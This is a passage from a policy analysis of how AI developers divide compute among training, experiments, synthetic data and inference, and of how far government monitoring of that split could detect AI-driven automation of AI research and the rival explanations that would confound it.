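With s = 0.5, internal inference peaks at about 27 units, when A is a little under 2, and then falls, even though AI does a growing share of the research. When A goes from 4 to 16, the developer wants twice as much labour for each unit of experiment compute. But each unit of inference now supplies four times as much labour, so the developer needs fewer units and moves the compute it frees up to experiments. A government that saw only the share of compute going to internal inference would see 25 per cent at both A = 1 and A = 4, although AI would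 have gone from doing a third of the research labour to doing two-thirds.

So AI could take over research without the share of internal inference rising. Nor does a rise prove that AI systems have become better researchers. If A stays at 1 and total compute triples to 300, with the same 50 units of human labour, internal inference rises from 25 to 42 per cent of the total, whatever the value of s. AI's share of the research labour then rises from 33 to 71 per cent, which is real automation but comes from buying chips.

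The model treats all research labour as interchangeable, which overstates what the AI systems can do. OpenAI reports that its agents, working on their own, succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of tasks in writing code for the systems that serve models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that if inference grows much faster than human labour, and agents can only do some parts of research, each extra unit of inference is worth less. A developer in that position might limit internal inference until its agents could do the remaining tasks. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the last of these tasks could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics.

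The model also takes the compute available for research as given, and doesn't determine how much compute a developer should spend on final runs, synthetic data or serving customers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a more elaborate model of automated research, leaves the question of how to divide compute among all its uses to future work. It is plausible that final runs would stay flat during software-led progress, but neither model derives this.

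### Are experiments and researchers substitutes?

The changes to look for are opposite in the two halves of the table, so it would help to know the real value of s. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it from the behaviour of four developers. Their theory, like the illustration, defines research labour as human labour plus AI labour that grows with inference compute. It adds a feedback loop in which research improves the algorithms, and better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers.

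Whitfill and Wu wanted to know whether this loop could make progress explosive without any new chips. In their model, it could if s is above 1 and new ideas don't become too much harder to find. If s is below 1, a shortage of experiment compute stops the acceleration unless each improvement in algorithms makes the next one easier to find. They consider that unlikely, since human researchers alone could then set off an explosion.

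To estimate s, they looked at how companies reacted to prices. As chips get cheaper relative to researchers' pay, a company that can easily replace one with the other will use far more compute per researcher. Cost minimisation gives this equation, where H is the number of human researchers, w is their pay and r is the price of compute:

ln(K/H) = s·ln(w/r) + constant

If s is 2, compute per researcher quadruples when researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of compute. If s is 0, compute per researcher doesn't change. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI did none of the research labour before 2025, so they could measure labour by headcount.

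The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. The dataset has 27 observations, one per company per year, although the dates given in the paper add up to only 25. Headcounts come from the data firm PitchBook, training compute from Epoch AI, and chip prices from cloud rental rates. Pay figures come partly from company accounts and partly from sources such as job postings and Glassdoor.

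The estimate for raw compute is 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. At that value, doubling relative pay would raise compute per researcher sixfold.

Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which experiments have to grow with the models they aim to improve. If a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, the number of experiments near the size of frontier models matters more than raw compute. They represented this number as research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a constant for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

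The two results come from the same history. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, as they would if compute were a good substitute for researchers. But frontier training runs grew so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than pay. If companies kept spending more on experiments as they got more expensive, they probably couldn't replace them with researchers.

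| Sample or method | s, raw compute | s, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Excluding 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, which is fair for near-frontier experiments but less so for raw compute. The raw compute estimate falls to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently, which is below the dividing line of 1 between substitutes and complements. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of about 0.65, so it is also compatible with a value below 1.

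A bigger problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute. The Information had reported a 1:3 ratio of research to training compute at OpenAI in 2024, and they applied it to every company in every year. In the version with near-frontier experiments, this assumption makes the number of experiments constant. They acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot.

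Their ratio matches the research and training figures in OpenAI's investor documents, but it is unclear what OpenAI counts under each. If final runs used only about a tenth of R&D compute, as Epoch AI estimates, then everything else used about nine times as much compute as the final runs, not a third as much. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't bias the elasticity, but a ratio that changed over the years would. Regular reports of the compute split would let anyone redo the estimate with the missing numbers.

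Whitfill and Wu don't decide between their two versions, and they plan randomised trials to measure the elasticity more directly. OpenAI has asked its researchers related questions about what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of the team's compute and, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its headcount. Taken at face value, the answers suggest that losing 30 per cent of the compute would hurt about as much as losing 40 per cent of the people. They don't show how the trade-off changes when compute becomes scarcer, which s measures.

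### The forecast published with AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. One of its supplements, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), predicts how the leading developer would divide its compute along the way. Dean based the 2024 column on OpenAI and described this part of the forecast as "a best guess not an informed forecast". The table shows the first and last quarters of 2027. "Internal inference" is what Dean calls research automation.

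| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Internal inference | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| External inference | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Average compute, H100-equivalents | 250,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 7 million | 15 million |

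Internal inference stays at 6 per cent of compute throughout 2027, while the research speed-up from AI rises from fourfold to 2,000-fold. Dean argues that a higher share would produce an abundance of research labour but leave too little compute for experiments. A developer in the illustration behaves the same way when s is below 1. By the end of the year, the same 6 per cent runs twice as many AI researchers at nearly twice the speed, because Dean's developer has more chips and smaller models.

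The 2,000-fold speed-up is harder to reconcile with this reasoning. In the illustration with s = 0.5, research output can't exceed 200, three times its level without AI, however good the AI researchers become. That model is far too crude to refute the forecast. Still, if experiments are scarce enough to keep internal inference at 6 per cent, that scarcity should also limit how much research can speed up.

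In the forecast, final training's share of compute halves, but the number of chips doing it rises from 100,000 in 2024 to 3 million in late 2027. Pre-training falls from about 640,000 chips in 2026 to about 150,000, while post-training uses the rest of the final-training chips. A developer would reveal this shift by reporting Chan and colleagues' seven categories, but not by reporting a single figure for final runs.

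Some of the forecast can now be compared with company figures and outside estimates. Dean expected the leading developer to spend $30 billion on compute in 2026 (or $40 billion, in another table in the same document). OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion.

The 40 per cent for training runs in 2024 looks much too high as an estimate of final training. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's final runs took about 7 per cent of all its compute spending that year. Part of the gap arises because Dean counted attempts at next-generation models whether or not OpenAI released them. But even the runs Dean describes come to only about 22 per cent of a year's use of 250,000 chips. They are four months of pre-training and two and a half months of reinforcement learning, each on 100,000 chips.

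Dean's starting figure for experiments, 4 per cent, looks too low. By Epoch AI's estimates, about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 went to R&D other than final runs. If synthetic data took 20 per cent and internal inference 1 per cent, as Dean assumed, about 45 per cent would be left for experiments. This estimate combines two uncertain sources, but it is already more than the 35 per cent that Dean predicted for late 2027. A government that used 4 per cent as its baseline could mistake an ordinary report for evidence of a sudden shift into research.

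Dean's numbers for internal inference look more accurate. OpenAI reports that in October 2026 its median researcher used $2,400 of inference a day at customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. With the same invented total of 2,000 researchers, that would come to at least $2.4 billion a year, or about 5 per cent of $50 billion. Dean's forecast is 4 per cent for 2026 and 6 per cent for 2027. Inference costs OpenAI less than the customer price, and use was far lower at the start of the year, so the average for 2026 is probably below Dean's 4 per cent. But use at the 90th percentile doubled between September and October, so there is no sign of the plateau yet.

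The evidence on external inference is mixed. In the forecast, its share of compute falls from 33 per cent in 2024 to 28 per cent in 2026. The estimates from Tom's Hardware suggest that Anthropic's share fell between early 2025 and early 2026, as Dean expected, but OpenAI's probably rose in 2025.

### What a rise or fall in each category would mean

The most direct sign of software-led progress would be models that keep improving while compute for final runs stays flat, but one release is not enough evidence. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each whole-number generation of GPT. But OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI still expected growth in training compute to resume, because OpenAI would have more compute relative to the size of its runs. Several flat generations in a row would be much stronger evidence. A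 large increase in compute for final runs would mean that at least some of the progress was hardware-led, even if methods were also improving.

A larger share for experiments means that a developer is using more of its compute to look for better methods. If experiments and researchers are complements, this share should also rise once AI labour becomes plentiful. OpenAI shows early signs of this. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, as staff used coding agents more and the company had more compute available. OpenAI also expects that compute could become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks ease. But more experiments may not use more compute, since agents might run many small tests where people ran a few large ones.

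A fall in experiments could mean that the developer has cut back on research, or that its agents have become so good at choosing and designing experiments that it needs fewer of them. In the illustration with s = 2, experiments shrink from 75 units to 6 while research output rises almost sixfold. Data on internal inference would help to distinguish between the two explanations, because internal inference would rise sharply if agents were replacing experiments.

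For this reason, the sum of experiments and internal inference is a safer guide than either alone. In the illustration, compute moves between the two in a direction that depends on s, but the total stays at 100. In Dean's forecast, their combined share rises from 5 per cent in 2024 to 41 per cent in late 2027, but very little of the increase comes from internal inference. A government still needs separate figures, because the balance between them would give some indication of whether experiments or research labour was holding back progress.

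The figure for internal inference is most useful alongside a measure of what the agents achieve with it. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. If success rates like these kept rising while internal inference took a smaller share of compute, the most likely explanation would be that agents were achieving more with each unit of inference. If the success rates and the share both fell, automation would probably have stalled.

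Knowing which staff use the inference would also help. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that agent output for OpenAI's typical research employee had grown 124-fold since December 2025, and that usage was growing faster in research than in any other part of the company. If usage had grown just as fast in sales and accounting, the growth would be much weaker evidence about research.

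Synthetic data is the hardest category to interpret. A larger share can mean software-led progress, because the developer is using compute to get better training data instead of a larger training run. But generating the data takes a lot of hardware. Dean guesses that, for one kind of data in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o produced about 16 tokens for each one good enough to keep. If better filtering or a better model cut that to 8, the developer could make the same data with half the compute, and the share would fall because methods had improved. In the forecast, the share goes from 20 to 27 per cent and back to 22 while research keeps accelerating, so a change in the share would mean little without the amount of data produced and some measure of its quality.

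External inference mostly reflects customer demand and is mainly useful as a comparison for internal inference. A fall in its share of compute could also mean that a developer is keeping its best models for itself. Dean expects this in 2027, because the developer delays releasing models that are speeding up its own research. Even then, the number of chips serving customers grows from 75,000 in 2024 to about 2 million in late 2027, so the change would be hard to see in the company's sales. It would be more unusual for the amount of external inference to fall while customers were still asking for more. A developer that turned away paying customers to free chips for research would presumably expect the research to be worth more than the lost sales.

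## What else could produce the same changes?

Developers also change their compute split for reasons unrelated to better methods. One that buys more chips will probably run more experiments, and one that finds a way to serve customers with less compute will have a larger share left for research. A government would need figures besides the split to avoid mistaking either change for software-led progress.

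### Growth in the total

A category's compute can grow because the developer's total grows, because the category takes a larger share, or both:

growth of a category = growth of the total × growth of its share

In the invented example, a developer's R&D compute doubled from 100 to 200 units. Experiments rose from 50 to 110 units, and their share of the total rose from 50 to 55 per cent, so they grew by a factor of 2 × 1.1 = 2.2. Internal inference rose from 5 to 40 units, and its share rose from 5 to 20 per cent, so it grew by a factor of 2 × 4 = 8. On a logarithmic scale, the larger total accounts for 88 per cent of the growth in experiments but only 33 per cent of the growth in internal inference.

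Most of the recent growth in Anthropic's research compute also came from growth in its total compute. By Tom's Hardware's estimates, the company's spending on compute for everything except serving customers rose about 4.9-fold from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while its total compute spending rose about 3.8-fold. The non-customer share of spending grew about 1.3-fold, so the larger total accounts for about 84 per cent of the growth (log 3.84 divided by log 4.94).

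These are dollar estimates, and both figures for non-customer spending are lower bounds. If free access cost less in one or both years than Tom's Hardware allowed for, the result could be anywhere from 79 to 89 per cent. It would be higher still if much of the 2025 cost of revenue was not compute.

Rising prices can also inflate the total. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30 per cent that year. If Anthropic had paid 30 per cent more for every hour, it would have received only about three times as much chip time for 3.8 times the spending. That is an extreme case, since multi-year contracts cover much of its capacity.

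The calculation divides up growth in spending rather than growth in capability. Having more total compute can also speed up software progress, because a developer with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods sooner. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to roughly fourfold growth in computing power each year. At that rate, a developer that never changed how it split its compute would still quadruple the amount it used for experiments every year.

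Anthropic's internal inference, by contrast, grew much faster than its total compute spending. According to Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the value of this use at customer prices rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. Total compute spending roughly tripled between the first and third quarters, which accounts for only about a fifth of that growth on a log scale. Customer prices are an imperfect guide to compute, especially if staff moved to more expensive models, but that could hardly explain an increase this large.

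To distinguish growth in total compute from a change in how it is split, a government would need each developer's total, preferably in chip-hours and FLOP as well as dollars. Outside estimates like those Epoch AI publishes for five large developers could serve as a rough check.

### A temporary change in training method

OpenAI's move from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 in 2025 fits the hypothesis. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) finds that GPT-5 very likely needed less compute for its final training run, although it was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Meanwhile, according to press reports, OpenAI projected that its R&D compute spending would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

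The saving came from new post-training techniques. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem before answering, and extra post-training became far more useful. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques could cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold with no loss of performance. In its example, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training achieves the same performance that previously took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

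OpenAI could have used the new techniques on a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Scaling up post-training takes many experiments, which are slower on large models, and a lot of carefully designed data. OpenAI was probably also under pressure to release quickly, because Anthropic's models had been beating its models at coding and many people had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023.

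The improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 therefore came largely from software, but the fall in final-run compute was probably temporary. Post-training initially used so little compute that developers could multiply it without adding much to the total. Epoch AI cites one estimate that it grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that began at 1 per cent of pre-training compute would equal it after eight months, and further growth would make the final run much larger. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5.

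Public evidence does not yet show whether that prediction was right. GPT-6 Astra topped Epoch AI's capabilities index in September 2026, but the index measures test results, not compute. Chan and colleagues point out that many leading developers stopped disclosing their pre-training compute in 2024. Epoch AI described its own data on closed models as limited from early 2025 onwards.

It is also uncertain whether GPT-5 cost more to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Epoch AI thinks it probably did, because total R&D compute was rising. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the company's spending that year also covers work on later models.

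A temporary change can last long enough to look permanent. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, while compute for the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. The largest runs did not always produce the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for instance, did not clearly outperform smaller competitors. A government that tracked only the best models would have concluded that final runs had almost stopped growing.

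The most useful extra figures would be the pre-training and post-training FLOP for each developer's best model and its largest run, over several generations. If post-training were merely catching up, its FLOP would rise quickly and total FLOP would eventually rise too. Sustained software-led progress would be more likely if post-training and total FLOP both stayed flat while the models kept improving.

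### Cheaper serving, scarce chips and changing demand

Suppose a developer uses 60 units of compute on R&D and 40 on serving customers. If better software halves the compute needed to answer each request, and customers send as many requests as before, serving falls to 20 units. R&D then rises from 60 to 75 per cent of the total, although nothing in research has changed.

Serving costs can fall this quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its Opus 5.5 model cost customers about 40 per cent less per task than Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 cost about 25 per cent less than Fable 5 for typical workloads. According to Tom's Hardware, the company attributed both cuts to lower prices and better efficiency, and said it made them "while preserving our margins". If Anthropic meant percentage margins, its own cost per task must have fallen by about the same proportion as the price. Lower prices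 attract more use, so total serving compute could have risen or fallen.

A shortage of chips can also reduce the external share. When customers want more than a developer can supply, external inference depends on how many chips managers assign to it. A developer will report a high R&D share whether it holds back chips for research or just protects its usual research budget while new customers wait.

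The opposite can happen when chips arrive before there is enough customer demand to use them. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and has committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Hindustan Times. If demand grew more slowly than the company expected, it could give the spare chips to researchers or leave them idle. Either would lower the share of compute used to serve customers.

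*Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute costs rose to 58 per cent of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. They were about 48 per cent in the second quarter, based on Sacra's ratios. The increase could have meant a shift towards research, but Anthropic attributed the decline in its margin primarily to $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity it bought that quarter.

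The reported split can also change when customers switch to buying through cloud marketplaces. Marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. If a developer's cloud partners provided the compute for these sales, as OpenAI's did before 2026, such a switch would remove external inference from the developer's figures. In the example above, moving half the customers to a partner's cloud would also raise the R&D share from 60 to 75 per cent.

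A government could avoid much of this confusion by calculating final runs, experiments and internal inference as shares of R&D compute, leaving out inference for customers. But that would not help with comparing internal and external inference, as Chan and colleagues recommend. If a developer halved the compute per token for both staff and customers, the ratio of internal to external inference would stay the same. If it ran short of chips and restricted only its customers, the ratio would rise even if staff used the models no more than before. To tell these cases apart, a government would need the number of tokens served, the compute per token, the use of the developer's models on partners' clouds, and some measure of the demand the developer turned away.

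### Leaders and followers

A developer behind the leaders may use a larger share of its compute for final training runs, because it can copy methods instead of searching for them. If it later caught up and had to find its own methods, the share it uses for experiments would rise even if the industry's rate of progress had not changed.

Methods spread when researchers change jobs or talk to each other, and outsiders can also reconstruct them from public information. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. Several developers also released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first.

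A follower can also train on a stronger model's answers, a practice loosely called distillation. Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have got about 100 billion tokens this way, whereas around 4 billion can be enough to pass on much of a reasoning model's ability. It guesses that distillation could cut the compute a follower needs several-fold.

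The evidence that followers divide their compute differently is weak. Of the two Chinese companies that Denain and Wu examined, only MiniMax devoted a much larger share of its compute to final runs than OpenAI did, and that difference depends on including its Hailuo video models. Without them, the 90 per cent confidence interval for MiniMax's share runs from 6.4 to 23.5 per cent, which includes the estimates for both Z.ai and OpenAI. Copying also hasn't removed the need for experiments, since both Chinese companies still used most of their R&D compute for work other than final runs.

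A leading company's release decisions can affect its followers' figures. If a leader kept its best model for internal use, followers could no longer train on that model's answers and might have to run more experiments. Their splits would then appear to show a shift towards software-led progress.

Industry averages can change because the mix of companies changes. For example, a leader and a follower might each have 100 units of compute, with the leader using 10 per cent on final runs and the follower using 30 per cent. Together they use 20 per cent. If the leader triples its compute and the follower doesn't grow, the combined share drops to 15 per cent, though neither company has changed its split.

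Following each developer over time would therefore be safer than comparing developers with each other. A government should also know how far each developer is behind the leaders and how much of its training data came from other companies' models. Outsiders can estimate how far behind a developer is. In October 2026, for example, Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 did about as well on tests of cyber skills as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

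### Idle and underused chips

Experiments can take up more chip time without doing more computing. Suppose a developer uses 40 chip-hours on final runs at 30 per cent utilisation and 60 on experiments at 20 per cent, so that each category does the same number of operations. If crashes and waiting reduce utilisation in experiments to 15 per cent, the same experiments need 80 chip-hours. Their share of chip time rises from 60 to 67 per cent, but they still account for half of the operations.

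AI agents could raise or lower the share of chip time that goes to experiments. They might fill the cluster with badly planned jobs, or they might notice crashes at night and restart the work before anyone comes in. Faster restarts would improve utilisation, and experiments could then take a smaller share of chip time while AI systems were taking over more of the research.

If a pre-training run starts late, the chips reserved for it may sit idle, and a developer could count those hours as final training, experiments or neither.

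Chip time for final runs can also fall when the developer uses a faster number format. Denain and Wu assume a peak of 1,513 trillion FLOP per second for MiniMax-M2, which MiniMax trained with 8-bit numbers, and 989 trillion for 16-bit training. At the same utilisation, the same number of FLOP would take about 35 per cent fewer chip-hours with 8-bit numbers.

If developers reported idle time separately and gave the utilisation for each category, a government could tell whether research involved more computation or just occupied more chips.

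### Compute as a share of R&D spending

If AI systems replace researchers, a developer should spend relatively more on compute and less on people. Chan and colleagues propose measuring this with the capital share:

capital share = R&D compute costs ÷ total R&D spending × 100

The total includes salaries and other costs as well as compute. Developers already keep the necessary records for budgets and tax, so Chan and colleagues consider the metric highly feasible. But they warn that the share can also rise because of larger training runs, higher chip prices or wasted compute.

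In the hypothetical cases below, a developer starts with $60 million of R&D compute and $40 million of staff costs, and has no other R&D costs.

| What changes | Compute, $ million | Staff, $ million | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Chip prices rise by 30% | 78 | 40 | 66% |
| The final run costs $20 million more | 80 | 40 | 67% |
| $10 million of internal inference replaces a quarter of the staff | 70 | 30 | 70% |
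| The same, and the remaining staff get a 50% pay rise | 70 | 45 | 61% |

The last case is plausible because AI systems can make human labour more valuable before they replace it. Chan and colleagues expect its value to rise as long as some necessary tasks still depend on it. Pay could then rise along with automation and keep the capital share nearly flat.

The public figures for OpenAI don't show a clear trend. If OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, as Epoch AI estimates, the capital share was about 64 per cent, but it could have been anywhere from 51 to 77 per cent because the amortisation is uncertain. In 2025, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft alone were 55 per cent of its R&D costs, and it also rented chips from other companies.

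For Anthropic, the available ratio is compute as a share of all operating costs, including the cost of serving customers. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) gives $7.33 billion out of $12.65 billion for 2025, or 58 per cent. The amended prospectus implies about 55 per cent for the first nine months of 2026. The ratio fell slightly while internal use of Claude grew more than 250-fold. It fell partly because Anthropic paid much larger fees to the cloud companies that sell its models. The true capital share, which leaves out those fees, may have moved differently.

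A change in the capital share would be easier to interpret with the price per chip-hour, the number of researchers and their average pay. Chan and colleagues also suggest reading it with the compute split to see whether the extra money went to training or inference.

### What the split would miss

A developer can make large software gains without changing how it splits its compute. If it used 30 units of compute on final runs, 50 on experiments, 15 on synthetic data and 5 on internal inference in two successive years, a government would see no change in the split. But if its methods became four times as efficient between those years, the second year's final runs would achieve what previously took 120 units.

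Software gains can even make final runs larger. A developer that learned to use much more post-training compute productively would have a good reason to buy it, which is why Epoch AI expected training compute to start growing again after GPT-5. A government that took larger final runs as a sign that methods had stopped improving would be wrong in this case.

Detecting such gains would require knowing how much compute a developer needs to reach a fixed score, for both training and inference. Chan and colleagues note that this measure may require training models that the developer has no other use for, and that it does not show whether the best possible performance is improving. The compute needed to score 50 per cent on a test could fall every year while the highest score anyone can reach stays at 75 per cent. The measure also does not identify the cause of a gain, because better data or larger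 training runs can improve efficiency too.

Timing is another problem. In April 2026, the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude first exceeded its monthly personnel costs, excluding share-based pay. Rai reported this in November, from the company's amended filing. A 250-fold increase between January and September is about one doubling a month, similar to the rate Epoch AI found for OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents.

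With growth that fast, averages go out of date quickly. If internal inference doubled every month and used 1, 2 and 4 units over a quarter, a quarterly report would give an average of 2.3 units. Two months after the quarter ended, the developer would be using 16 units, about seven times as much. Monthly figures would help, but Chan and colleagues caution that by the time any of their lagging metrics shows a worrying trend, a government may have much less time to act.

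The table pairs each observation with another possible cause and the figures that would help to identify it.

| Observation | Rival explanation | Separating figure |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments and internal inference use more compute | The developer's total grew | Total compute in chip-hours and FLOP |
| A better model has a smaller final run | A temporary change in training method | Pre-training and post-training FLOP over several generations |
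| External inference takes a smaller share | Serving became cheaper | Tokens served and compute per token |
| External inference takes a smaller share | Chips were scarce, demand slowed or customers moved to a partner's cloud | Unmet demand, idle capacity and use on partners' clouds |
| A developer's experiment share rises | It caught up and can no longer copy others | Distance behind the leaders and training data from rivals' models |
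| The industry's final-run share falls | Developers with low shares grew fastest | Separate figures for each developer |
| Experiments take more chip-hours | More crashes, waiting or idle reserved chips | Utilisation by category and idle hours |
| The capital share rises | Higher chip prices or larger training runs | Price per chip-hour, researcher numbers and pay, and the compute split |
| The split stays the same | Methods improved equally in every category | Compute needed to reach a fixed score |

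## Could all developers define the categories in the same way?

A government can compare developers' figures only if the developers sort their computing jobs into categories in the same way. Chan and colleagues warn that developers may sort them differently because their research workflows differ. The European Union, California and an industry body already have rules for counting training compute, but those rules are designed to determine whether a single model exceeds a threshold. A compute split has to account for everything a company's chips do in a year.

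### Three ways to sort a job

A developer could sort its jobs by operation, by purpose or by outcome.

Sorting by operation separates jobs that update a model's parameters, such as pre-training, from jobs that only run a model, such as answering a customer. Sorting by purpose means that whoever starts a job records what it is for. Sorting by outcome means waiting to see whether the job's product, such as a set of parameters or a dataset, becomes part of a released model.

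The table applies all three rules to an invented ledger of 100 units. For simplicity, the pre-training line includes the updates during post-training, all the small experiments are training runs, and the developer meant to release the model from the abandoned run.

| Job | Units | By operation | By purpose at the start | By outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of a released model | 12 | Updates a model | Final training | Final training |
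| Its rollouts | 8 | Runs a model | Final training | Final training |
| Its synthetic data | 10 | Runs a model | Synthetic data | Final training |
| An abandoned run | 9 | Updates a model | Final training | Experiments |
| Small experiments | 25 | Updates a model | Experiments | Experiments |
| Evaluation | 4 | Runs a model | Experiments | Experiments |
| Internal agents | 7 | Runs a model | Internal inference | Internal inference |
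| Customers | 25 | Runs a model | External inference | External inference |

If the developer classifies compute by operation, 46 units go to updating a model, but only 12 of them update the model that customers get. If it classifies by purpose, final training is 29 units at first, because that includes the run that later failed, and 20 once the developer moves that run to experiments. If it classifies by outcome, final training is 30 units, because the released model also trained on the synthetic data.

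Inference varies just as much. It is 25 units if it covers only customers' use, 32 if it also covers the developer's own agents, and 54 if it covers every job that runs a model without changing it.

The choice of rule can also change the reported trend. Suppose that next year pre-training stays at 12 units, rollouts triple to 24 and synthetic data doubles to 20. Final training stays at 12 under the operation rule, but rises from 20 to 36 under the purpose rule and from 30 to 56 under the outcome rule. Two developers with identical ledgers could therefore give a government opposite answers about whether final training had levelled off.

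None of the rules works alone. Sorting by operation can't distinguish a rollout from an answer to a customer, or a final run from an identical run that the developer discards. Sorting by purpose depends on what staff write down, and plans change. Sorting by outcome may mean waiting months, and it is hard to say which work contributed to the outcome. If a small experiment showed which data to use, it improved the released model, so in a sense it contributed to the release. Counting all 25 units of small experiments as final training for that reason would raise the final training total from 30 units to 55.

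These disagreements used to matter much less. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the EU was drafting its AI Act. The other stages used so little compute that including or excluding them made little difference to the total.

### How existing rules count

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the most detailed rules and define training compute in two ways. For most models, it means compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters. For models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's category for the most capable models, it means the cumulative compute used in training. Developers also use this wider definition to check whether a model has passed the threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

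Under the wider definition, developers should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. They can leave out compute that helped only "through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research or failed attempts at making synthetic data. They can also leave out purely diagnostic work, including evaluation and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). In the ledger, this gives 30 units.

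The compute used to generate synthetic data counts in full, including for samples that the developer throws away. In the European Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for generating all 100. For many language models, training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, and about 2 of those are for running the model. If the model that generates the samples is the same size as the one trained on them, the developer uses 200 operations to generate all 100 samples for every 60 it uses to train once on the chosen 10. Counting only the chosen samples would reduce the 200 to 20.

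Synthetic data that anyone can access is exempt, because it may be indistinguishable from other public data. This makes sense for a developer that downloads a dataset and can't tell how it was made. But as written, the exemption also covers a developer that makes and publishes the data itself. If the developer in the ledger did this, its total would fall from 30 units to 20, even though its chips had done the same work. A developer like the Allen Institute, which publishes its training data, could leave out most of its work on synthetic data.

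California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". Rollouts presumably count, since reinforcement learning can't happen without them. The definition does not mention synthetic data, abandoned runs or evaluation. The most natural reading gives 20 units, but a lawyer could argue for 30 by counting the generation of synthetic data as part of the original training run.

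The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI developers, recommends leaving out discarded versions and branches of a model because the final model does not explicitly contain information from them. The recommendations don't cover rollouts or synthetic data, so a developer could claim to follow them whether it reported 12, 20 or 30 units.

Epoch AI's definition of "final training run" excludes the "derisking runs" that prepare for it. Denain and Wu include both pre-training and post-training but treat synthetic data generation as part of the earlier exploration, which gives 20 units. They also count only public releases, so they omit any models that companies served directly to customers without one. They doubt that this affected their results much, but it could matter more for a developer that sold its largest model to a few selected clients.

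| Definition | Synthetic data | Abandoned runs | Evaluation | Final training in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, cumulative | Included unless public | Left out if they yield only lessons | Left out | 30, or 20 with public data |
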